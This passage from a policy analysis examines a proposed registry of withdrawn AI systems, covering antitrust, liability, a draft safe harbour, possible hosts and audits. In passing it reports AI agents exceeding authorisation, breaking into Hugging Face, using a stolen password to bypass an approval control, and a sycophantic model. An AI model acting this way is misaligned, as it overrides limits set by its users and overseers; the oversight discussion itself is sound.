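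A narrow mandate would miss most of the withdrawals a registry is meant to record. GPT-6.1 Astra had caused no deaths or power grid disruptions when OpenAI decided not to release it, so reporting the withdrawal would be voluntary under all these proposals. Extending the mandate to every withdrawal would bring back both the trigger problem and Thierer's objection.

A possible compromise is a short mandatory notice that is easy to file. A firm that found a hazard on a defined list would have to report the system, the parent model, the type of hazard and the date. Firms could also choose to share the evidence, the suspected cause and the remedy, and in return would get legal protection and access to other firms' full entries. The notice would be enough for screening, and limiting it to a few fixed fields would resolve much of the complaint about useless data, but learning from the hazards would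 still depend on what firms chose to add.

The list of hazards would also need regular revision. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises lawmakers to include ways to change reporting thresholds as the technology develops. Congress wrote the Data Bank's 30-day threshold into the 1986 statute, so hospitals have had decades to plan around it.

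## Competition, liability and confidentiality law

Developers that share a record of withdrawn AI systems face two main legal risks. The record could help rivals coordinate, which competition law restricts, and people who sue a developer could use its own entries against it. No law in the United States or the EU appears to protect such a registry from both risks.

### Safety facts, release plans and boycotts

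In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which compares an agreement's harms and benefits to competition. In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and coordinated behaviour with the object or effect of restricting competition. If the object is anticompetitive, the authorities don't have to prove an effect.

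Telling rivals about a hazard carries the least antitrust risk. When Corvane reports that Tally used a stolen password, a rival can use the report to fix its own agent but can hardly use it to set prices. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court declined to treat even an exchange of prices as automatically illegal, so a court would very probably apply the rule of reason to a report about a password.

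Release plans are much riskier to share. If Corvane adds that Tally will return in June, a rival knows it can keep its prices up until then. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* likewise treats sharing incident reports and model vulnerabilities as close to ordinary cybersecurity sharing, and sharing release timing and training investment as closer to an antitrust violation. In *Banco BPN* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice held that an exchange of intended lending margins between banks in a concentrated market could, on its own, restrict competition by object.

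Tally is being retrained, and its registry entry includes this fact and the conditions for its return. Customers need both details, but rivals could use them to estimate a release date, so the host should remove them from the version rivals see.

In 1978 Northwest Wholesale Stationers, a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops, expelled one of them, Pacific Stationery, without a hearing, and Pacific lost its share of the cooperative's profits. The US Supreme Court held in 1985 that the expulsion wasn't automatically illegal, because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or exclusive control of something shops needed to compete. A small registry could probably expel a member on the same reasoning. A registry that held hazard data from every leading developer might well control something that rivals need, so it should have a good reason for expelling a member and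 give that member a hearing.

A joint refusal to deal on safety grounds carries even more legal risk. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that the American Gas Association had unfairly refused its burner a seal of approval after tests that its competitors influenced, and that gas companies wouldn't supply gas for burners without the seal. The Supreme Court ruled that these allegations described an automatically illegal boycott. In *IAZ* (1983), Belgian water suppliers and appliance makers had agreed that households could connect a washing machine only if it had a conformity label, which independent importers could not get. The European Court similarly held that the agreement had an anticompetitive object, even though it also protected drinking water.

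A hospital that reads Tally's entry and buys elsewhere has made its own decision. A buying group that requires every bidder to consent to a full query is probably safe under competition law too, at least in the United States. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Supreme Court said that automatic condemnation is mainly for cases where powerful firms boycott suppliers or customers to stop them dealing with a competitor. But the registry's members should never discuss with each other which suppliers to avoid.

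### Applying the Spanish credit register judgment to AI

Asnef-Equifax ran a register through which Spanish lenders could share information about their customers' solvency. An association of bank users challenged the register's authorisation, and Spain's Supreme Court referred the case to the Court of Justice. The Court ruled in 2006 that such a register does not in principle restrict competition if the market is not highly concentrated, the register does not reveal which lender supplied the information, and lenders have access on equal terms, in law and in fact.

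The condition on market concentration is the hardest for frontier AI to meet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a common measure of concentration, sums the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Five equal firms would score 5 × 20² = 2,000, and five unequal ones would score more. The US agencies' 2023 merger guidelines treat a score above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The Court of Justice set no numerical threshold. A market that included every seller of AI models would score lower, but frontier AI on its own would probably fail the condition.

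Failing the condition would not by itself make the registry illegal, but the developers couldn't rely on the Court's general assurance and would have to examine the registry's actual effects. Exchanging information is dangerous in a concentrated market because a few firms can easily follow each other's moves, but a description of a past hazard reveals little about what a firm will do next. Article 101(3) also permits a restrictive agreement that brings benefits such as technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of them, goes no further than necessary and doesn't eliminate competition. In the Spanish case, the Court accepted that some borrowers would pay more or be refused credit, as long as consumers benefited overall. The developers could similarly make a strong argument that the registry benefits consumers by making products safer.

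The Spanish register named borrowers but concealed lenders, because a lender's identity could reveal its market position or strategy to competitors. In an AI registry, the firm that files an entry usually also makes the product, so naming the product identifies the competitor that filed the entry. Only de-identified alerts can therefore meet the anonymity condition, and only if readers can't guess the source. This is a good reason to give named entries mainly to buyers and alerts to rivals.

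Equal access is the easiest condition to design for. The registry would have to admit Mistral, xAI and small developers on the same terms as its founders. High fees could exclude them in practice even if the rules didn't. A rule requiring firms to contribute reports in return for access would probably meet the condition if it exempted firms that have nothing to report.

### What US agencies and Congress have offered

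The US antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), consider sharing safety information broadly lawful but had issued no guidance on AI by late November 2026. In December 2024 they withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia opposed exceptions for particular industries and listed information sharing among the practices that need attention, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*.

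In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law for certain safety conversations. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking personally, replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of firms that want both new regulation and an exemption (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for a waiver, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Stanley Woodward, then running the DOJ's antitrust division, invited developers to bring him concrete concerns. He pointed to a 2014 statement in which the DOJ and FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threats was unlikely to break the law.

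Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also rejected an exemption but welcomed guidance, such as DOJ business review letters on specific plans. One objected to weighing safety against lost competition at all, citing *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). In that case, engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected safety as a defence for suppressing competition. A registry that doesn't suppress competition wouldn't need this defence, but an agreement to delay releases might.

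Guidance does not bind private plaintiffs or the states. On 18 September 2026, AI subscribers filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow development, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The claim is unproven and relies on public statements by the companies' executives. In July 2026, a federal appeals court revived a suit against Atlantic City casino-hotels that allegedly fed current, non-public prices and occupancy figures into shared software. A registry is also a shared platform, so its managers should keep such data out.

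Uncertainty about antitrust law seems to discourage cooperation. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation, the copying of a model's abilities by training on its outputs. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes this in support of new legislation. The article's authors belong to an organisation that had advised the legislation's sponsors. Companies may also use antitrust as an excuse for not helping competitors.

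Members of both parties introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress on 23 July 2026 as S. 5105 and H.R. 9914. The Senate text would protect firms that exchange information in good faith about listed AI security risks. One listed risk is AI that substantially reduces people's ability to oversee or control it, which might cover GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed its authorisation. The sycophantic GPT-4o update would not fit any of the listed categories.

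Developers would have to prove their good faith and show that no more than an insubstantial part of the exchange had another purpose. The bill would also protect agreements to delay a release if the firms notified the DOJ beforehand, but it would not protect boycotts or exchanges of prices and costs. The 2015 law on cyber threats, from which the bill borrows much of its wording, also excludes customer lists and "information regarding future competitive planning". The bill omits these two exclusions, and a law for registries should restore them.

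The bill concerns only antitrust law, so it would not stop a plaintiff from obtaining a registry entry. Congress does not appear to have passed it or any other antitrust exemption for AI safety in 2025 or 2026.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason. If the ventures notify the antitrust agencies, it also limits damages to actual losses instead of triple that amount. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* calls the protection partial. Just Security considers it generally unavailable to AI developers because their cooperation is too fast and informal. A registry would be a better candidate because it would have a written agreement from the start, but it is uncertain whether a court would treat it as a research venture.

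### When a plaintiff can use an entry

In a US federal lawsuit, each side can demand relevant, proportionate material from the other unless it is privileged. Marking a registry entry "confidential" doesn't prevent this, although a judge can limit who reads it. A company can normally keep its lawyers' advice private, but it would risk losing that privilege by copying the advice into an entry that rivals read.

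Whether a jury sees the entry may depend on when the injury happened. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence stops plaintiffs from using a later safety measure to prove negligence or a defect. If Tally had emptied a customer's account in February 2027, Corvane's withdrawal of Tally in March would be such a measure. However, courts often admit the investigation behind a measure, so a jury might still see the rest of the entry. Rule 407 would not help Corvane with a theft in July, because the entry would predate the injury.

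EU law is more favourable to claimants. The new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It applies to harm to individuals, so it would not cover a business customer's losses from Tally. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to comply. The Directive also lists recalls and other safety interventions among the factors courts consider when deciding whether a product was defective. A withdrawal could therefore help prove a defect in Europe even if an American court would not admit it for that purpose.

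Reading an alert creates a risk too. A rival that received the warning about passwords and did nothing would find it harder to claim that a similar theft was unforeseeable. Its lawyers might reasonably advise it not to read alerts, which would defeat the purpose of sending them.

### False entries

A firm that reports on its own product can still defame someone else. Suppose a small company built Restock, a medicine-ordering agent, on Corvane's Base 7 model. The company withdraws Restock and blames Base 7, but the real cause was a faulty connection to the pharmacy software. Corvane loses two contracts.

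An American defamation case is a close precedent for shared registries. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet told five subscribers, in confidence, that a builder called Greenmoss had filed for bankruptcy. A teenager working for the agency had mistaken a former employee's bankruptcy filing for the company's. A jury awarded Greenmoss $350,000, and in 1985 the Supreme Court upheld the award without requiring proof that the agency had known the report was false or recklessly ignored the truth. The report's confidentiality and small audience did not protect the agency.

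AI safety is more clearly a matter of public concern than one builder's finances, so American courts might demand stronger proof of fault in a lawsuit over a registry entry. Many states also protect statements made in good faith to people with a shared interest in them. EU countries have their own defamation laws, so an entry read in several of them could be subject to several standards. The small company could reduce its risk everywhere by reporting that it suspected Base 7 with low confidence, if that was true.

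### Trade secrets, personal data and investors

US and EU law protect a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The knowledge that a training method fails can be a trade secret, since it saves a rival an expensive experiment. Corvane should therefore file its theory about the reward only after every reader has accepted a duty of confidence. It also needs permission from customers or suppliers before it includes their secrets.

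The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for sharing personal data and allows firms to share only the data needed for their purpose. It sets stricter conditions for health data, which would include many of the conversations behind the GPT-4o rollback. The United States has no general federal privacy law, but state laws, sector rules and a company's own privacy promises may restrict sharing. Sharing invented prompts instead of real ones avoids most of these problems, as long as they don't reproduce details of real people.

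Securities law mostly affects the timing of disclosure. Suppose a listed developer shelves its main new model, and the news is likely to move its share price. Under US Regulation FD, a company that deliberately gives such news to investment managers or certain shareholders must publish it at the same time, unless the recipients have agreed to keep it confidential. This matters for the SAFE alliance, whose members include the investment manager BlackRock. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires listed companies to publish inside information as soon as possible, though they can delay under strict conditions, including that the information stays confidential.

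A listed firm should decide whether a withdrawal is material before it files an entry. It can file under a confidentiality agreement, but it must still make any public announcement the law requires. It also can't tell investors that a launch is on schedule after telling the registry that it has shelved the model. No one who reads the entry may trade on it.

### Four statutes that protect reports

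American law already protects safety reports in other fields, in quite different ways.

| Statute | Who gets protection | From what | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health Care Quality Improvement Act 1986 (hospital peer review) | Review bodies, their members and people who assist them | Damages, including in private antitrust suits, but not civil rights claims | Reasonable belief that the action improves care, a reasonable effort to find the facts, a fair hearing |
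| Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act 2005 | Hospitals, doctors and other providers | Subpoenas, discovery and use of the report as evidence, with narrow exceptions | Prepared for and reported to a listed patient safety organisation; original medical records stay available |
| Pilot records law (49 U.S.C. 44703) | Hiring airlines and those that supply records | Pilots' suits for defamation, invasion of privacy, negligence and similar claims | The pilot has signed a release; no cover for certain knowingly false records |
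| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act 2015 | Companies that share or receive threat information | Antitrust claims, suits over the sharing, public-records requests and most regulatory use | A cybersecurity purpose; removal of unrelated personal information |

The peer-review law protects participants from paying damages, but it doesn't protect their files from use in court, which state law largely governs. Congress passed it while Timothy Patrick, an Oregon surgeon, was suing competitors who had used a hospital's review process against him. A jury awarded him $650,000 on his antitrust claims, and the judge tripled the award. Hospitals can lose their immunity for three years if the government finds that they failed to report doctors to the National Practitioner Data Bank.

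The patient-safety law, by contrast, protects the report but leaves the hospital open to a malpractice suit based on other evidence. The pilot law depends on the pilot signing a release, and a company whose model appears in someone else's registry entry would have little reason to sign one.

### Whether the cyber-sharing law covers a misbehaving model

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since revived it only for short periods. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reported on 23 November that it was in force but would expire again on 11 December. A defence bill passed by the House would extend it through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*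 (2026) reported that Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, insists that a long renewal include a provision on speech. Information shared before a lapse stays protected, but companies can't plan a permanent registry around a law that may lapse every few months.

Just Security and Senator Schiff's office's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) both overstate the gap when they claim that existing law leaves AI risks uncovered. The existing Act defines a cybersecurity threat as an action "on or through an information system" that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security of a system or the information on it. The definition doesn't require the attacker to be human. OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face would arguably qualify, and so would Tally using a stolen password to defeat an approval control.

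The Act would not cover a model that flatters users, invents criminal allegations or gives lethal medical advice, because none of these is an attack on a computer system. It is doubtful whether it would cover a model that exceeds its instructions when working on a spreadsheet. Even in the Hugging Face case, the Act would protect technical details of the attack more clearly than an account of the training that led to it.

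### A draft safe harbour

A law for the registry could combine the patient-safety law's protection for reports with the cyber law's protection for sharing.

1. A firm gets protection for an entry that it files in good faith with an approved registry, on time, about a safety withdrawal or a listed hazard.
2. Nobody may demand the entry in a civil case or use it as evidence against the firm. Regulators may not use it to punish the firm. A judge may release it if it contains evidence of a serious crime.
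3. The original logs, test results, messages and complaints stay available to courts and regulators as before. The firm must preserve them, and witnesses must answer questions about what they knew.
4. Sharing safety facts through the registry doesn't in itself break competition law. Nothing here protects the exchange of prices, costs, customer lists or release plans, or an agreement to delay a product or refuse to deal with anyone.
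5. A firm or host is not liable for defamation over an entry unless it knew that a statement was false, recklessly ignored the truth, or left an error in place after learning of it.
6. Filing doesn't give up a trade secret or legal privilege. The firm must remove unnecessary personal data, and readers must keep the entry confidential and use it only for safety.
7. A member that receives an alert has 60 days to check its own systems. For harm during that time, nobody may use the alert to show that the member knew of the hazard.
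8. The firm must still warn customers and make every report that other laws require.
9. A firm that files a false entry, hides a reportable hazard or destroys evidence loses protection for that case and for any new entry in the next three years. Protection for other entries doesn't expire, even if this law does.

The cyber law creates no duty to act on a warning. Clause 7 is deliberately stricter, because a developer that has ignored an alert for a year deserves less protection than one that received it yesterday.

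The EU would need its own version. Clause 2 would conflict with the disclosure rules in the Product Liability Directive unless legislators amended them. Article 101 is part of a treaty, so legislators couldn't override it with an ordinary law, but the Commission could publish guidance or, if it had the necessary powers, exempt a defined category of agreements under Article 101(3).

Critics could fairly object that a safe harbour would shield negligence. The Institute for Security and Technology regards liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop that gives other duties their force. Suppose Corvane files its registry entry in March, puts Tally back on sale without fixing it, and a customer loses $2 million in July. A safe harbour could prevent the customer from using the entry in court, where it would otherwise be their best evidence.

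Under the draft, the customer couldn't use the entry but could still prove the case. It could obtain the pilot customers' complaints and Corvane's own test results, and question the engineers under oath about why Corvane put the product back on sale. The draft protects what Corvane told the registry, but Corvane remains liable for what it did with Tally. Wei and Heim suggest that learning and accountability may need separate systems, and the draft separates them this way.

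This reply works only if the original evidence exists and the customer can find it. A firm could try to write all its analysis for the registry and then claim that the whole file was confidential. Hospitals and patients have disputed similar claims under the patient-safety law. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), Florida's Supreme Court ruled that a hospital couldn't withhold incident reports required by state law merely because it had placed them in its patient-safety system. Clause 3 needs to make equally clear that a firm can't withhold ordinary engineering records by placing them in its registry file.

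A customer who doesn't know that Corvane withdrew Tally in March will find it harder to gather evidence. The draft should therefore make one exception to clause 2, requiring the firm to disclose in a lawsuit about a system whether it filed an entry and when. This would reduce the protection slightly, since the date suggests when the firm knew of the hazard, but the customer would know which month's logs to ask for.

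## Who runs the registry, checks it and corrects it

The draft safe harbour would protect only entries filed with an approved registry, so an organisation has to host the registry and earn the trust of the firms that file with it. The host could be a regulator, a public body without enforcement powers, an industry association or an independent contractor. Besides storing entries, it has to find withdrawals that firms didn't report, settle disputes and protect the entries from theft.

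### Regulators and other public bodies

A regulator has the most authority, because it can demand developers' records and fine those who hide them. But the same power makes developers reluctant to voluntarily report embarrassing near misses.

A regulator that depends on industry for technical knowledge can also end up with rules that suit the industry. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, set up after the 2010 blowout, found that the US Interior Department had adopted recommended practices from the American Petroleum Institute as formal regulations. The Institute was also the industry's main lobbyist, and one industry representative told the commission that its standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator". No meaningful federal rule covered well cementing. An AI regulator would face the same risk, since it would compete with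 developers for staff and could rarely match their pay.

Firms find it easier to trust a public body without enforcement powers because it can't punish them, as pilots do with NASA. However, it can't make a developer open its files, and it depends on politicians or another agency for its budget. The industry has less reason to capture such a body, but a government that wants to protect its country's leading AI companies might press it to soften an alert.

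### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The American nuclear industry created its own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards alongside strict government rules, and the utilities founded INPO two months later. It is a non-profit funded by members' dues, with a budget of about $110 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator. Its directors are senior executives of the utilities it inspects. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) lists 12 chief executives and two company presidents on the board, and a separate council of outsiders that could only advise.

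INPO looks for problems itself rather than waiting for members to report them. At the time of the oil spill commission's study, teams of about 20 people inspected each nuclear site every two years. About a third of each team worked for other utilities and joined for that inspection only. Each inspection took five to six weeks, including two on site.

INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathers the utilities' chief executives privately and shows them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it at the meeting, and a 5 leads to a shutdown. About 40% of plants got a 1 and only 10 to 15% got a 3 or 4. At the conference dinner afterwards, INPO names only the plants with a 1.

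Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer owned by the industry, charges lower premiums to plants that get high grades from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It also requires utilities to belong to INPO or arrange equivalent oversight. INPO can suspend a member that ignores its advice. In 2007 it said that it had never needed to, but that suspension would limit a utility's ability to get insurance.

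Members share operating experience through INPO, which posts lessons on a private website after removing the plant's name. Its reports on the most serious events set standards for every plant. After damage to the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002, every American nuclear station carried out INPO's recommendations, and INPO's teams reviewed each station's work. An AI registry that only sent out alerts would have no such follow-up. INPO attributed the damage partly to a weak safety culture, which two decades of its inspections had not prevented.

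Almost all of this is secret. Only chief executives and site managers see the assessments, and members may not pass reports to outsiders or use them for competitive advantage. Members also avoid using INPO's documents in lawsuits. Secrecy lets inspectors write bluntly, but it also keeps people who live near a plant from learning that it got a 4. INPO tells the NRC about serious problems at particular plants, and it must make sure the NRC is told of any defect that a utility is legally required to report.

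According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and a review by senior executives then gave it more power. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where employees slept on the job. The NRC eventually ordered a shutdown. When the owner submitted a plan to restart, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. INPO's criticism clearly mattered, but the change in leadership took more than three years and required a regulator with the power to close the plant.

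American nuclear plants run much more reliably than they did in the early 1980s, when a typical plant ran at 63% of capacity and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median was above 91%, and most plants had no such shutdowns. These are INPO's own figures, and the NRC regulated the same plants throughout. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, gives the utilities most of the credit in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO probably helped, but its secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much.

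### Whether AI developers suffer from one another's accidents

The usual explanation for INPO's success is that an accident at one plant hurts every utility. The title of Rees's history of nuclear safety, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this idea. Three Mile Island kept the American industry from expanding for three decades, and the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan led Germany to close its reactors. Utilities also share costs directly, because losses at one plant fall on the insurer they jointly own. In an opinion blog, Devanney argues that the Price-Anderson Act, the nuclear liability law, created a "suicide pact" by making operators insure one another.

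One AI developer's safety failure can affect the others. Within weeks of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, other companies had drafted reporting duties for the whole industry. A panel in California later recommended stricter reporting rules for all large developers. A catastrophe caused by one model would very probably lead to restrictions on the rest.

In less extreme cases, developers can gain from a rival's trouble. When the US government forced Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5, it left other companies' models on sale, so customers could switch to those. O'Brien and colleagues worry that competitors that care less about safety may outpace a firm that pulls a model early. Utilities have had less to gain from one another's shutdowns, because many serve different regions.

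The Oil & Gas Journal said a body like INPO would not suit offshore drilling because the oil industry is more fragmented than nuclear power, its technologies are more varied, collective action raises antitrust concerns, and companies worry about exposing proprietary information. Frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers, so fragmentation is a smaller problem among them, but the antitrust and trade secret concerns apply at least as strongly.

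Even in nuclear power, newcomers are less convinced that they need INPO. Camacho (2026) reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit fully. Meanwhile, the NRC's chairman cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer inspections. If newcomers stay out of INPO while the NRC inspects less, nobody may inspect them as closely as INPO inspects the older plants.

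A registry's operators can't assume that AI developers will police each other out of self-interest, but they could create some pressure by asking insurers and large buyers to require membership. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) bases its grades mainly on inspections, so a utility doesn't automatically pay higher insurance premiums for reporting a problem. An AI insurer could similarly base premiums on whether a developer had passed an audit of its reporting, rather than on how many entries it had filed.

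### A contractor that pools airlines' data

Competing airlines pool their safety data through Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which the FAA and the industry launched in October 2007, according to ASIAS's *About* pages. The FAA pays for it, but the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, handles the data. The business aviation trade association NBAA (2017) said that MITRE's position as a trusted third party reassures operators worried about privacy.

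The data includes digital records from flights and reports by crews, mechanics and air traffic controllers, all with identifying details removed. Agreements with the data's owners set out what MITRE's analysts may query. The analysts can search across many airlines for hazards that no single airline would notice in its own records. An executive board of airlines, other operators, labour groups, manufacturers and government agencies must authorise each study.

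Outsiders get very limited access to ASIAS, an aviation safety data-sharing program. The Flight Safety Foundation described an agreement that lets the NTSB, the accident investigator, ask ASIAS for help only after an accident in the United States involving an American airline.

Participants account for more than 99% of American airline operations, according to NBAA, which suggests that rivals will hand sensitive data to a contractor they trust. MITRE looks for patterns in millions of flights, so it can remove names and still have plenty to analyse. But an AI registry might get only a few dozen entries a year, and readers could trace many of them to their source even with names removed.

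| Host | Trust among firms | Authority | Funding | Exposure to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Low for voluntary reports | Can demand records and impose fines | Taxes or fees | Industry may supply its standards and expertise |
| Public body without enforcement powers | High | Almost none | Public budget or another agency | Low from industry, more from politicians |
| Industry association, such as INPO | High among members, lower outside | Peer pressure, suspension and links to insurance | Members' dues | High, because members choose the board |
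| Independent contractor, such as MITRE | High if it has no stake in the industry | Whatever its contract allows | Whoever signs the contract | Mainly from its funder, when the contract comes up for renewal |

A contractor looks like the best host for an AI registry if its contract gives it the right to audit members. Developers, deployers, outside researchers and public bodies could share a board on which no group has a majority. SAFE's draft would let government agencies observe but not control, which limits regulators' influence but leaves industry in charge. Members could pay fees fixed for five years, so no firm could threaten to cut the budget after an unfavorable audit. The contractor would still need a regulator's backing, because otherwise a firm could refuse an audit and leave the registry.

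### Finding entries that firms never filed

The host could start with an audit of each member's records. Server logs show when each model version stopped answering requests, and minutes of release meetings show which candidates the developer rejected. An auditor can compare these records with the registry and ask the developer to explain each gap.

Suppose a developer retired 200 versions in a year and disguised five safety withdrawals as routine retirements. An auditor who examined 40 of the 200 at random would have about a 68% chance of picking at least one of the five. Examining another 40 the next year would make repeated concealment risky. INPO, the US nuclear power industry's safety organization, borrows inspectors from other utilities, but an AI registry should use its own staff because a rival's engineer would learn too much about the developer's unreleased models.

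Whistleblowers can direct auditors to cases that a random sample would miss. If the host asked a developer about one model the day after an employee's tip, the developer might guess who had talked. Unless the danger was urgent, the host could instead wait and include that model among the 40 in the next audit.

Outside evaluators also know about models that were never released. An evaluator that tested six models for a developer and saw four released could ask what happened to the other two. Its contract may forbid it to tell anyone about them, so registry members should agree to let their evaluators give the host a confidential list of the models they tested.

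The host can compare its entries with company notices, press reports and public incident databases. Wei and Heim note that such databases lack industry support and often lack the information needed to learn from a failure. The databases can still show that a system has disappeared, and the host can then ask why.

### Estimating how many are missing

The overlap between the registry and a public list gives a rough estimate of how many withdrawals neither contains. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

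Suppose the registry has 30 entries, researchers know of 20 withdrawals from public sources, and 12 cases are on both lists. The registry contains 12 of the 20 public cases, or 60%. If it contains 60% of all withdrawals, its 30 entries imply a total of

(30 × 20) / 12 = 50

The registry would then be missing 20 withdrawals. Eight are on the public list and the other 12 are on neither.

Chance alone makes this estimate imprecise. With a standard correction for small samples, the 95% range is 38 to about 61. The lower end is the number of different withdrawals on the two lists.

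The true number is probably higher than 50, because a well-publicised case is more likely to be on both lists. Journalists notice it, and the developer would find it hard to leave out of the registry. Suppose there were 100 withdrawals, 20 prominent and 80 obscure. Firms file 70% of the prominent ones and 20% of the obscure ones, which gives 14 + 16 = 30 entries. The public learns of 80% of the prominent ones and 5% of the obscure ones, which gives 16 + 4 = 20. On average, 12 cases will be on both lists, about 11 of them prominent and one obscure. The formula still gives 50, which would mean the registry is missing 20 withdrawals, but it is actually missing 70.

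Other errors can make the estimate too high. If researchers failed to recognise two of the 12 shared cases because the product had a different name on each list, the overlap would fall to ten and the estimate would rise to 60. Firms might also see no need to file a case that is already widely known, which would reduce the overlap too.

The method is of little use for models shelved before release, since these almost never become public. A confidential list from evaluators would be a much better comparison for them. Coverage can be high when several sources report. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most of those reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed.

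### From filing to return

When Corvane files its entry about Tally, the host should first check that the named version existed and that Corvane withdrew it. The host can then try to reproduce the failure, which for Tally should take no more than a couple of hundred test runs. The entry could carry the label "filed", "records checked" or "reproduced" to show how far the host has got. An urgent warning should go out before these checks are finished, with a label that says so.

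A firm also needs the right to reply when the host or another firm files an entry that affects it. In the earlier example, a small company withdrew its medicine-ordering agent, Restock, and blamed Corvane's Base 7 model, although the real cause was a faulty connection to the pharmacy software. Corvane could have ten working days to reply, and its reply would appear next to the accusation. If the two firms still disagreed, the host would mark the entry as disputed and send it to three engineers who worked for neither firm nor their competitors. The engineers could run Restock with a different model and the same connection. If it still failed, they would reject the accusation against Base 7.

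The host would then amend the entry and notify everyone who had read the old version. Auditors should still be able to read the original text, because a buyer who rejected Base 7 in May may later need to prove what the entry contained at the time.

An entry about a hosted system can stop appearing in buyers' searches once the developer has deleted the faulty version or, say, five years after that version was last used. Entries about downloadable weights shouldn't have a fixed time limit, because a copy is as dangerous after ten years as on the first day. In both cases, the registry should keep the lesson permanently, with identifying details removed, because another developer could make the same mistake much later.

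Unlike a driver who completes treatment, a repaired AI system is a new version, so it should have its own identifier and a link to the old entry, which stays in place to warn people about the faulty version. The outside laboratory that checks Tally before its return should use some tests that Corvane hasn't seen. Otherwise, Corvane could train Tally to pass the tests without fixing the underlying behaviour.

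Tally could pass the 3,000 clean runs required for its return and still have a failure rate of about 0.1%. If it prepared 10,000 payments a month, that would mean ten unauthorised attempts. The payment software therefore has to keep rejecting approvals from the agent, and Corvane should start with a few customers and watch the logs before restoring service to all 40. O'Brien and colleagues expect outsiders to play a larger role in the recovery when an incident is severe and other companies' models are likely to have the same flaw. The INPO panel played a similar role at Peach Bottom when it reviewed the owner's recovery plan.

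### Logs that expose silent changes

Corvane might later persuade the host to rewrite Tally's entry to show one failure in 600 runs instead of 18. An append-only log would expose the change, because the host can add records to it but can't alter old ones unnoticed. *The Agent Record* (2026), an IETF draft that is not an internet standard, describes such a log for the histories of AI agents. A withdrawal registry could use the same design.

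Each record in the log includes a hash of the record before it. If the host changes Tally's entry, the entry's hash no longer matches the one in the next record. The host could hide the change by recalculating all the later hashes, so the design adds outside witnesses. At regular intervals, the host signs a single hash that summarises the whole log. Each witness checks that the new log extends the one it saw last time, signs the summary, and publishes its signature somewhere the host can't edit. If the host rewrote the log after March, a university holding the March summary could show this in June.

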